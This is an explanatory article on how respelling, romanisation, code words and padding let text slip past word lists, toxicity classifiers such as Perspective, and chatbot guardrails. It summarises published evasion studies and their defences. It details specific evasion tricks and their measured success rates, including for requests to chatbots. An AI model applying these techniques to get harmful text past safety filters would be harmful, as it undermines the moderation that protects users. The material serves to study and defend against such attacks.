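# Respelled and romanised text as a way past toxicity filters: how it works, how it is measured and what defends against it

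## What text filters do and what respelling changes

A text filter is a program that checks written messages for abuse, threats or requests for dangerous help, usually before anyone else sees them. Websites run filters on comments and live chat, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Respelling is any change to how a word is written that still lets readers work out the word, such as "dezain" or "d3sign" for "design". Some people respell an insult or a forbidden request to get it past a filter, and this often works because filters depend on the exact letters far more than human readers do. Many other people respell words for unrelated reasons, so a filter that blocks every odd spelling will also block a lot of ordinary writing.

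### Four kinds of filter

The oldest kind of text filter is the word list, in which a program compares each incoming message with a list of banned words and acts on any match. Early forum software typically replaced the offending word with asterisks or a milder word. Word lists are still in everyday use. Discord, a chat platform, lets the people who run a community set up three lists of their own, with up to 1,000 keywords each. Matching ignores capitals but is otherwise exact, including spaces, so the keyword "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but not "testfilter". Putting a wildcard in front of "cat" makes the list catch "bobcat" and "copycat" too. This helps against people who add letters to a banned word, but it also catches harmless words that contain one. When a message matches, Discord can block it, alert the moderators or bar the sender from posting for a while. YouTube also catches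 close matches and may hold a comment that contains one for up to 60 days for the channel to review, according to Google's *Learn about comment settings*.

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for abuse, hate, threats or similar content. It learns which features of a text go with which label by training on many messages that people have labelled, rather than using a list. The best-known example is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google and Jigsaw took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". A developer sends in a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Other scores cover insults, threats, profanity and so on. Jigsaw's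 *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion.

Perspective's first users were publishers, including the New York Times and Vox Media, which built it into their comment systems. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 29 used it to remove toxic text from the training data of language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and mentions weaker demand for a standalone tool. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers a free classifier of the same general type. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists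 thirteen separately scored categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and "illicit" advice such as how to shoplift.

With chatbots, the harmful text may be a question, an answer, or an answer that is harmful only in view of the question. A guardrail is a separate model or service that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model. Guardrails are used mainly by the companies and developers who run chatbots. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides the screening into two tasks, judging whether the user's request is unsafe and judging whether the response is unsafe given that request. Many guardrails are themselves language models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) credits Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, with one of the most widely used open designs. In this design, the guardrail is instructed to classify the text using a list of risks.

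A guardrail often returns a verdict and a label. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, returns "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", then a category of harm and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused. A streaming version checks a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time while the chatbot is still producing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says this version flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, which keeps a single stray result from stopping a harmless answer.

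Some guardrails also take a written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a developer's policy together with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and later revise it without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning through a policy is slow and expensive. In its own products, it first uses small, fast classifiers to select which content the reasoning model should check. If the small classifier misses a respelled message, the more capable model never examines it.

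Refusal training, which developed alongside guardrails, teaches the language model itself to decline harmful requests. The input is the whole conversation, and the output is the reply, which may be help or a refusal. The developer trains the model before release, so everyone who uses it gets the result by default. There is usually no separate score to inspect or setting to adjust. OpenAI describes a form of refusal training called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the safety policies directly and reasons about them. The company still runs classifiers around the trained model as additional safeguards.

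### From a score to an action

Somebody must choose a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Coral, a comment system that news sites use, scores comments with Perspective and sets the threshold at 0.8 by default, according to its manual page *Toxic Comments*. Comments that score lower appear at once. When a comment scores higher, the software warns the writer and offers a chance to rephrase it. If the revised comment still scores too high, a human moderator accepts or rejects it.

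Other services let users adjust the threshold. When the streaming site Twitch (2016) launched its AutoMod tool, streamers could choose among four levels of strictness, and the tool kept flagged messages out of the chat until a moderator had reviewed them. Qwen3Guard similarly treats its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. In its current developer guide, OpenAI advises against using its moderation scores to block text automatically and suggests using them to route it, for instance to human review.

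Hartmann and colleagues object to reading a Perspective score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a comment is toxic, although Coral shows moderators the figure as a "Toxic Probability Score". Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, which no real comment section resembles. They also criticise researchers for choosing cut-offs such as 0.7 ad hoc, often without reporting them. The same cut-off can also give different results after a model is updated. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and when other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, 49% fewer scored above the toxicity threshold. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate their cut-offs as it upgrades its model.

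Wherever the threshold sits, the filter makes two sorts of mistake. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through (the false-negative rate, in statistics). The false-flag rate is the share of harmless texts that it marks as harmful (the false-positive rate). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter checks 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
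|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, and the false-flag rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even at that 5% rate, 45 of the 125 flagged comments, more than a third, are harmless, because there were nine times as many harmless comments as harmful ones. A lower threshold would catch more harmful comments but also flag more harmless ones, and a higher threshold would do the reverse.

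That trade is worse for some categories than for others. For its moderation model, OpenAI reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises, across all possible thresholds, what share of harmful texts the model catches and what share of its flags are right. A perfect score is 1. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. These results are on public test data from 2024, and a different mix of texts would give different numbers.

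The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that get past the filter or draw a harmful answer, and each study defines it in its own way. Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 harmful comments, and 60 of those 80 get through once they are respelled. The attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The miss rate over all 100 comments is now 80%, if the 20 that passed before still pass. If the texts were requests to a chatbot, and the chatbot refused half of the 60 that got through, a study that counts only harmful answers would report 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The same attack can yield any of these numbers, depending on what a study counts and what it divides by.

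### What counts as respelling

Romanisation means writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script, as when a Russian speaker types "spasibo" for "спасибо" (thank you). A phonetic respelling keeps the sound of a word but changes the letters, like "dezain" for "design". Noisy spelling covers typos, repeated letters, digits or symbols in place of letters, and added spaces, as in "d e s i g n". Code-mixing means using words from two languages in one message, often all in one script. For example, "Kal meeting hai, please don't be late" begins in Hindi ("There's a meeting tomorrow") and ends in English. Code-mixing does not itself change any spelling, but it often accompanies romanisation, as it does here.

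Several other tricks hide words from filters without respelling them in this sense. Writers can replace a letter with a look-alike from another script, such as a Cyrillic "о" in "coffee". The computer stores a different character, but the reader sees nothing unusual. An emoji can stand for a word, which leaves no letters to restore. A code word is a different word, such as "panini" for "pandemic", and readers have to learn it or guess it from context because sounding it out does not help much.

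A filter gives a text *x* a score *s(x)* and compares it with a threshold *t*. To evade the filter, an attacker needs a respelled text *x′* with *s(x′)* below *t* that readers still take to mean what *x* meant. Getting below the threshold is easy when the filter is a word list, since any spelling that is not on the list will do. But the more the attacker changes a word, the fewer people can read it. Researchers tested this trade-off experimentally with algospeak in 2026.

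With a chatbot, the reader is the language model behind the filter. A respelled request has to pass the guardrail, remain clear enough for the model to interpret, and avoid triggering the refusal it learned in training. If a guardrail also checks the output, the answer has to pass too, and respelling the request makes a harmful answer in standard spelling no harder to detect.

Within weeks of Perspective's launch, Hosseini and colleagues showed that small changes to a word could sharply lower its toxicity scores. They took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's own demonstration website and altered the rude words by repeating or swapping letters or adding dots or spaces. Scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Adding one "i" to "idiot" lowered the score of a sentence about climate change from 84% to 20%, far below the 80% at which Coral's software would have intervened.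 Adding "not" to the original sentence, which removed the insult, lowered its score only to 73%. The score evidently depended much more on the familiar spelling of the word than on the meaning of the sentence. Classifiers today process text as subword tokens, pieces often a few letters long, so respelling a word changes its tokens too.

The experiment was tiny, though. The authors picked the phrases and alterations by hand and tested them on a single day in February 2017, on a system that Jigsaw later retrained. They also noted that Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings. Their attacker does better than random misspelling because it tries one alteration after another and keeps what works.

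### From leetspeak to algospeak

People were respelling words long before toxicity classifiers existed. Leetspeak, from "elite", developed in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, the dial-up forerunners of web forums. Its users swap letters for digits and symbols of similar shape, so that "leet" becomes "1337". One theory is that they invented it to get around the text filters of the people who ran the boards, though it also served to keep newcomers out. Web forums and online games later had word filters too, and users evaded them by putting symbols between letters or misspelling the banned word. Administrators responded by adding common variants to the list, making the filter skip spaces and punctuation, or punishing evasion as a separate offence. Stricter matching also caught innocent text. A filter that skips spaces can find a swear word in "as suspected", and in the early years of the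 internet filters often removed the name of the English town of Penistone.

"Algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", dates from about 2021 and means the coded language that people use on social media to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined. It includes phonetic respellings, such as "seggs" for "sex", and code words, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "dead". The technology writer Anil Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, reports hearing "unalived" even in spoken conversation, where there is no automated moderation to avoid. His post is an opinion piece and gives no data. Dash observes that much algospeak responds to censorship that its users only presume, because they don't want to risk posting the plain word. He also points out that algospeak defeats filters that readers have chosen for themselves, so someone who uses a tool to hide posts about sexual assault will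 still see those that respell the word.

Even deliberate evasion can be innocent. People who support one another through suicidal thoughts or after sexual violence use algospeak because they fear that a filter will mistake their posts for harmful ones. Others make typing errors, stretch "so" to "sooo" for emphasis, spell words the way they say them, or respell them for fun. Many people also normally write in romanised, code-mixed text. Jigsaw lists Hinglish, the everyday blend of Hindi and English, separately from Hindi among the languages that Perspective supports.

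## How far a word can be altered and still be understood

"Dezign" is easy for people to read and for a program to match to "design", while "dzyne" is harder for both. How far a writer can alter a word to get past a filter and still be understood depends on the kind of alteration and on what the reader already knows.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) modelled this trade-off mathematically in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* and tested their model on language models. They start from Herbert Clark's theory of conversation, in which speakers shape what they say for the people they address while bystanders may overhear. In algospeak, the filter is the bystander, and the writer relies on common ground (what writer and reader both know) to keep the message clear to the reader but obscure to the filter.

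### Twenty sentences, seven kinds of alteration

The researchers wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each stating a common falsehood about COVID-19, and checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified every one as misinformation. GPT-4o also identified the six words in each sentence that most influenced its classification. A researcher then altered these words step by step, starting with the most influential, until about half the sentence had changed. Applying seven strategies at five levels of alteration to each sentence produced 700 altered sentences.

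One of the strategies changes a word into a non-word ("m4sk" for "mask"), another changes it into a different real word ("musk"), and a third respells it phonetically ("Kovit" for "Covid"). The others are abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and code words. The last three are not respellings but are useful for comparison.

Seven language models then took two tests. In the detection test, each model judged three times whether an altered sentence contained misinformation, and the majority verdict counted. In the understanding test, each model tried to restore each altered word, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

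To summarise the results, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

*U(d)* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*d* − *m*)))

Here *d* is the level of alteration, roughly the number of altered words, and *U(d)* is the share of sentences that readers still understand. The midpoint *m* is the level at which that share falls to half, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. If *m* is 3 and *k* is 2, understanding drops from 88% at two altered words to 12% at four. If *k* is 0.5, it drops only from 62% to 38%. The share of sentences that pass the detector follows the same curve flipped over, rising as the writer alters more words.

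Fillies and colleagues use "modulation" to mean alteration, and define the "majority understandable modulation" as the lowest level of alteration at which fewer than half the readers can recover the meaning, averaged over many texts. On a curve that fits well, this level is *m*. The more common ground people share, the higher it is, so a group that has used the same codes for years can alter words more and still follow. The paper's chart for code words departs from this definition and uses the same label for the point where most models stop *detecting* the misinformation, which is the other half of the trade-off.

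The detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| Strategy | Altered words at which half the sentences pass as harmless | Altered words at which the model restores only half |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling that is not a word | above 5 | above 5 |
| Spelling that is another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |
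| Phonetic respelling | 5.2 | above 5 |

Half the false statements passed with about 2.7 code words, compared with a fitted estimate of 5.2 phonetic respellings. With four code words, 80% passed. But the model restored a single code word only 40% of the time, and did worse as the number of code words grew, while it restored most phonetic respellings no matter how many there were.

In the paper's formula, the evader's best choice is the level that maximises the share of readers who understand multiplied by the share of messages that pass. One code word passes about 7% of the time on the fitted curve and GPT-4o-mini restores it 40% of the time, for a product of about 3%. With more code words, understanding falls faster than evasion improves. Five phonetic respellings pass about 46% of the time and the model restores more than half of them, so the product is above 23%. These products are rough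 because one figure counts sentences and the other counts words. Still, phonetic respelling works much better for a reader who has never seen the code, even though the detector catches it more often.

That suggests altered words spread in two ways. A stranger can sound out a phonetic respelling the first time they see it, so it can work immediately on a large public platform. Before a code word can reach a crowd, it has to circulate among people who already know it, or appear often enough in revealing contexts for others to guess its meaning. Once a group has learned the code word, the 40% figure no longer applies to them, and the code word has the advantage over a respelling.

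If a language model can restore a phonetic respelling, a filter can in principle do the same before it scores the text. With a code word, the filter needs a current list of codes or enough context to infer the meaning. But a filter may not always need to recover the original word, because a model can flag text that it cannot decode. Claude, Anthropic's model, still flagged most statements containing five emoji, although its fitted midpoint for restoring the emoji was only 2.7.

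### How solid the numbers are

The ordering of the strategies is more believable than the numbers. The 5.2 for phonetic respelling lies beyond the five levels tested. For GPT-4o-mini this is a small extrapolation, because the curve fits the five levels closely and has already reached 46% at the last one. For most of the other models, the phonetic curve is almost meaningless. The paper reports adjusted R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than a flat line through the average. For phonetic respelling and detection, only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, an Alibaba model, score above 0.4, and GPT-4o scores −4.5. The curves for spellings that are not words fit little better.

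The bad fits are partly to be expected if the alteration has little effect, because flat results have no S-shape for the curve to match. In that case, however, the midpoint is not a real measurement. Five of the seven models have a phonetic detection midpoint of exactly 5.1, evidently the highest value the fitting allowed, so the true midpoint is somewhere above five, if there is one. In the understanding test, the fit for xAI's Grok put the phonetic midpoint at about minus one altered word, which is impossible.

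For GPT-4o-mini, the main text also gives different midpoints from an appendix table. The main text gives 2.7 words for code words and 5.2 for phonetic respellings, while the appendix gives 3.7 and 5.0, which reduces the gap from 2.5 words to 1.3. Code words still have lower midpoints across all seven models in the appendix, ranging from 1.7 to 3.7, while no phonetic midpoint is below 4.4.

The understanding results are weaker. No human readers took part, as Fillies and colleagues acknowledge, and results differ between models. Claude and both GPT models restore most phonetic respellings across the whole range tested, whereas the midpoint for the Mistral and Qwen models is about three altered words. Those two models come from different companies and differ greatly in size, yet their understanding midpoints match to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies. An error in the data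 seems at least as likely as such a remarkable coincidence.

Restoring the original word is also a poor test of whether someone has understood a paraphrase. A reader who sees "face covering" knows what it means, but a model that fails to turn it back into "mask" counts as not understanding. This matters for the advice Fillies and colleagues draw from the study. They argue that moderators gain if evaders move from paraphrases to more code-like forms such as abbreviations, because detection improves and fewer people understand. But in their own fits, all seven models restored abbreviations better than paraphrases, and abbreviations were clearly easier to detect for only two of the models.

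It is unclear how far these results apply to abuse. A false claim about masks depends on several words together, so a detector can miss one and still recognise the claim from the rest, whereas an insult may depend on a single word. In 2017, one extra letter in "idiot" was enough to collapse Perspective's score. Replacing "mask" with a code word can also turn a false statement into one that is merely odd, in which case a model that doesn't label it misinformation has arguably not made a mistake. The test used only 20 sentences, so each one accounts for five percentage points, and all 20 came from researchers rather than from people trying to get past a real filter.

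*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check using 2,000 real posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two annotators marked every coded expression, and the researchers then asked language models to find the posts that contained one. GPT-5.4, given four examples but no list of techniques to look for, caught 80% of the posts with altered spelling, 65% of those with sound-based substitutions and 56% of those that gave an ordinary word a new meaning. Code words were again harder to catch than visible spelling changes, this time with a newer model and text that real users wrote.

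Sound-based substitutions did worse here than the COVID-19 experiment would suggest. A likely reason is that Firoozfar and colleagues include ordinary words that sound like the intended one, which have no odd spelling to mark them as coded. The task also differed, since a model could spot coded language without judging whether it was harmful. The researchers added posts that contained known coded terms, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common each technique is.

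### What human readers can recover

Sound seems to help people read misspelled words. *The role of phonology in lexical access in teenagers* reports reading times for correctly spelled words and several kinds of misspelling, among teenagers with and without a history of dyslexia. Misspellings generally slowed readers down, but least when they kept the word's sound and changed its letters very little. For those misspellings, the study detected no increase in the length of the first look at the word. Misspellings that did not keep the sound added 149 milliseconds of viewing time for older teenagers without a history of dyslexia and 235 for those with one. Averaging over readers hides the fact that a respelling one reader hardly notices can be an obstacle for another.

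This study measures reading speed, and a reader who slows down may still understand. Legibility is also hard to predict from edit distance, a common measure of how far a respelling has moved from the original. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to get from one spelling to the other. "Dezign" is one edit from "design" and "dezain" is three. "D e s i g n", with spaces between the letters, is five edits away, but almost anyone can read it.

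For *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters with look-alike characters from over 100 scripts and showed paid volunteers two versions of the same word side by side, without the original. The volunteers said which version was easier to read, or that both or neither were legible. For 93% of the pairs in the test set, at least two of the pair's three judges gave the same answer, so legibility is not just a matter of taste. But a simple statistical model that used only the number of replaced letters and their distance from the originals matched the researchers' own judgement just 56.7% of the time.

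The result does not apply directly to phonetic respelling, because look-alike characters leave a word's spelling visually intact. The volunteers also saw single words without a sentence around them, and context would have helped. Still, the result casts doubt on any trade-off curve whose horizontal axis is a count of changes. Seth and colleagues did much better with a model that processes images of the words. It classified single altered words as legible or not with an F1 score of 0.91 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), so which letters change, and into what, evidently matters more than how many change.

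Shared knowledge between writer and reader can matter even more. In 2012 Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examines 2.4 million posts from the community that used them. Its members switched to respelled tags, which became more frequent and less like the originals over the next two years. Tags three or four edits from the original grew fastest. About 52% of the Instagram posts contained a respelled tag, compared with 15% of similar posts on Twitter, which had no ban. Nearly all the respelled tags on Twitter were a single edit from the original.

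More distant spellings drew slightly more likes and no fewer comments, which suggests that they were not simply harder to understand. People in the community knew what the tags meant, and photographs and other tags supplied context, so writers could alter the spellings more than they could have for strangers. Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers used the most extreme spellings and moved back towards standard ones the longer they stayed. They suggest that the newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged. Some may also have been old members returning under new accounts after a ban, who cannot be distinguished from real newcomers in the data.

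### Why creators choose one respelling over another

People who respell words on a real platform have to infer the detection curve from what happens to their posts. In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators from the United States, Britain and Canada, with between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. The creators made videos about sex education, books, comedy, gay and lesbian life and other subjects they considered harmless. Most had received notices for breaking the rules, and some believed that TikTok had also hidden their videos without telling them. They respelled words to keep their videos up while making sure that the intended viewers could still find and understand them.

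Creators worked by trial and error, typically changing a character or two in a suspect word first and moving on when they thought the filter could detect the new spelling. One said that TikTok could recognise "s3x", so people now had to say "seggs". Another trusted a new word such as "unalive" more than an old word with punctuation in it, and code words and altered spellings ranked in the same order in the COVID-19 experiment. Others doubted that well-known code words still worked, because they assumed TikTok had added them to its list. Several had given up on written respellings and used emoji, or gestures such as a nod and widened eyes.

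These are beliefs about a hidden system, and the interviews do not show which spellings TikTok detected. A few creators suspected that much of the effort was unnecessary, and one called algospeak "a hyper-paranoid kind of language". The researchers found their interviewees by searching for known algospeak terms, so nobody who had decided against using algospeak took part.

Five creators also said their audiences found the odd words funny, which gives people a reason to spread a respelling even when no filter blocks the original. But for six of the 19, the benefits did not make up for the frustration of feeling forced to write this way. One sex educator complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making videos that were "genuine and helpful".

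## Why classifiers miss a respelled word

Creators on TikTok were guessing how a hidden system worked. When a filter's design is public, we can trace a word from its letters to the final score and find the step where the filter fails to recognise a respelling. A word list fails immediately and a classifier a little later, though newer designs can recover some of the lost information.

### From letters to a score

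A word list needs an exact match, so if it contains "idiot", the spelling "idiiot" counts for no more than "umbrella" would.

A classifier over whole words starts with much the same lookup but attaches a number to each word. *Feature extraction*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the usual method. The program splits the text at spaces and punctuation and counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs. The vocabulary comes from the training messages, and the program ignores any word outside it. By default it also ignores single letters, so it counts nothing in "d e s i g n".

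Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word points towards toxic messages and negative if it points towards harmless ones. To score a message, a logistic classifier adds up the weights of its words and a constant called the bias, then converts the total *z* to a number between 0 and 1:

*score* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bias is −1.5, "idiot" has a weight of 3.0, and "you", "are" and "an" have weights of 0. For "You are an idiot", *z* is −1.5 + 3.0 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82, just above the 0.8 threshold at which Coral's software acts. For "You are an idiiot", the program has no weight for the last word and adds 0, so *z* is −1.5 and the score is 0.18.

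A neutral sentence such as "You are an engineer" also scores 0.18 if "engineer" has no weight either way. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to catch the respelled insult would also flag every message made up of neutral words. Other toxic words in the message can still raise its score. If "stupid" has a weight of 2.0, "You are a stupid idiiot" scores 0.62.

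A respelling can even lower a sentence's toxicity score. Many neural classifiers replace every unknown word with one shared marker, which they learn to associate with toxic or harmless text as they would any word. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes a hate-speech model that had linked the marker with harmless text. The model passed 89% of the merely offensive tweets in a test set, while four other models passed between 23% and 40%. It did so because its small vocabulary lacked over 40% of the words in an average sentence of that set, not because it was better at telling crude tweets from hateful ones. If the marker had a weight of −0.5 in the invented classifier, "You are an idiiot" would score 0.12, less than the sentence about the engineer.

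Some classifiers count short runs of characters instead of words. In an example from scikit-learn, "words" and the typo "wprds" do not match as whole words. But they share four of their six pairs of neighbouring characters, counting the spaces at either end. "Idiot" also has six pairs. Suppose each has a weight of 0.5 and unfamiliar pairs have a weight of zero. Doubling the second "i" keeps all six pairs, so the score stays at 0.82. Swapping two letters to make "idoit" keeps only three, and the score falls to 0.50. Real weights would vary more, because many harmless words contain "id" or "ot".

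### The tests of 2017 and 2018

Hosseini and colleagues could only submit text to Perspective and look at the scores, so they had no direct evidence of where in the model the detection failed. But two of their observations fit the account above. An altered word that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to lower that of another, as expected if the failure occurs when the program looks up the word. They warned that an attacker could therefore collect altered words in a reusable dictionary. Most misspelled or random words also received the same score, 34%, as if the model had a default score for words it could not recognise.

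Gröndahl and colleagues ran a much larger test the next year. They reproduced seven hate-speech models from earlier papers. Two of the models counted runs of up to five characters, and the other five worked with whole words. The researchers then used programs to alter the hateful messages in each model's test set in six ways. Four of these swapped two letters inside a word, replaced letters with digits, split words with a space, or removed all the spaces. The other two added 10 to 50 innocuous words at the end, taken either from a list of common English words or from the harmless part of the training data.

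The researchers also tried adversarial training, which means adding altered examples with their correct labels to a model's training data. The table gives F1 scores for hateful messages, for a character-based logistic classifier and for a word-based neural network:

| Alteration | Character-based | Character-based, after adversarial training | Word-based | Word-based, after adversarial training |
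|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Words from harmless messages added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing the spaces turned each message into one long unknown word, and none of the five word-based models scored above 0.01. Neither character-based model scored below 0.47 under any alteration. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that using characters instead of words was the most effective protection they found.

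The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both character-based models learned from Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and all the word-based models learned from tweets, which averaged about 20. A longer text contains more evidence, and 50 extra words dilute it less. Still, some of the difference comes from the models' designs. A space in the middle of a word prevents a word-based model from recognising the word, but leaves intact most of the short character sequences that a character-based model uses.

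Adding innocuous words made both types of model perform worse, even though the hateful words were still spelled correctly. In the invented classifier, if "love" has a weight of −2.0, adding it to "You are an idiot" lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.38. Gröndahl and colleagues object that adding a few kind words to a hateful message doesn't make it ordinary, although a few hateful words can make an ordinary message hateful. This trick doesn't work on a word list, which acts on a match regardless of the surrounding words.

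Adversarial training helped a good deal but did not fully solve the problem. After retraining, all seven models came within 0.04 to 0.09 of their original F1 scores on messages with swapped letters. Six of the seven did better on digits than on swapped letters, probably because each letter always became the same digit, so the retrained model had the exact respelling in its vocabulary. Swapping letters can produce many spellings of a long word, and the training data contained only some of them. For word-based models, retraining was useless against missing spaces, since it could only teach them whole comments as single words. The test also favoured the defence, because the same programs altered the training and test messages, whereas someone trying to get past a real filter can choose a different alteration.

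When Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the altered phrases from 2017, Jigsaw had updated Perspective, and phrases that had once scored between 2% and 20% now scored between 38% and 94%. The sentence with "idiiot" scored 94%. But combining two of the researchers' own alterations brought all nine phrases below 40%, the score below which Perspective labelled a text unlikely to be toxic. By the time *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) repeated the check, Jigsaw had moved to a character-level model, and the 2017 alterations again failed to get past it.

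### What happens to a subword token

No vocabulary of whole words is ever complete, because the number of distinct words keeps growing as one collects more text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Modern language models, and the classifiers built on them, therefore use subword tokens, which they can combine to represent any word.

Byte-pair encoding is a common way to choose the tokens. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and merges it into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and merges again, tens of thousands of times. In the textbook's miniature collection, "set new new renew reset renew", the algorithm first merges "n" and "e", then "ne" and "w", which makes "new" a token. To split a new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order. Most common English words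 end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in pieces.

A misspelled word is usually rare. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o keeps "doctor" whole but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". The tokeniser of mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, splits the typo into "doc" and "tro".

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector for "doctor" reflects the many sentences in which the word appeared. "Doct" and "ro" have their own vectors, which reflect whatever words those pieces came from, and the tokens' ID numbers don't show that the two together resemble "doctor". The pieces can also be misleading. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a typo for "nature", which splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". The first piece is an unrelated word.

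A word-based classifier has no way to recover a respelled word. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, has further layers that can reassemble the word from its pieces by combining information from different positions in the text. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, traced how this happens in three of Meta's Llama models. They scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. At each layer, they compared the vector of the original word with the vector of the scrambled word's last piece.

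The vectors for a word and its scrambled form were unrelated at the input, even when the scrambling was light, but became more alike from layer to layer. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the match was nearly perfect by the final layer. With all of them scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. In the largest model, the vectors for heavily scrambled words moved away from the originals again in the later layers.

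Blanking out the rest of the sentence made little difference to these results, which suggests that the models were relying on the letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) argues instead that context is important, because when a scrambled spelling could stand for either "form" or "from", the sentence usually makes clear which one fits. The two findings are compatible because Wei and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters. Few words that long share the same letters, so the models rarely needed context to identify them.

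Large language models can cope well with words split in unusual ways, but many toxicity classifiers are far smaller. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama models with 8 billion parameters could repeat more than 90% of such words, although the models could not tell these correctly spelled words from real misspellings. Even when a chatbot recovers a word, it may not refuse a harmful request that contains it.

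The way a tokeniser splits respelled words explains part of the damage, but a respelling that happens to be another word can do harm without being split. Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenisers on easy multiple-choice questions. Noise such as typos and missing spaces reduced accuracy on English questions by 15% on average, and by 14% for the model that processed single bytes (in English, roughly single letters). That model did better on ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes, losing 4% compared with an average of 11%. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although both words are common enough to be single tokens.

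### When the rest of the message is enough

A classifier can still judge a message correctly when a word is misspelled if the rest of the message provides enough information. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested this on BERT, a Google model that has served as the basis for many classifiers, by having it judge whether texts were positive or negative. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text. It fell to 91.7% with a single typo in the least informative word of each text, to about 86% with a typo in a random word, and to 69.0% with a typo in the most informative word.

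Someone who respells an insult to evade a filter will naturally change the most informative word, which may be the only informative one. Spam tends to contain many signs that it is spam, which may be why the spam filter's scores in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) mostly stayed high after mild alterations.

When a whole message is damaged, the classifier loses the context too. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 3,000 tweets. Deleting 15% of the characters reduced its F1 score from about 97% to 76%. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), heavy typos broke so many words into pieces that BERT's input became about 30% longer, and its accuracy at judging sentiment fell by about a fifth. Both experiments generated the errors automatically, so they measure the effect of sloppy typing better than that of deliberate evasion.

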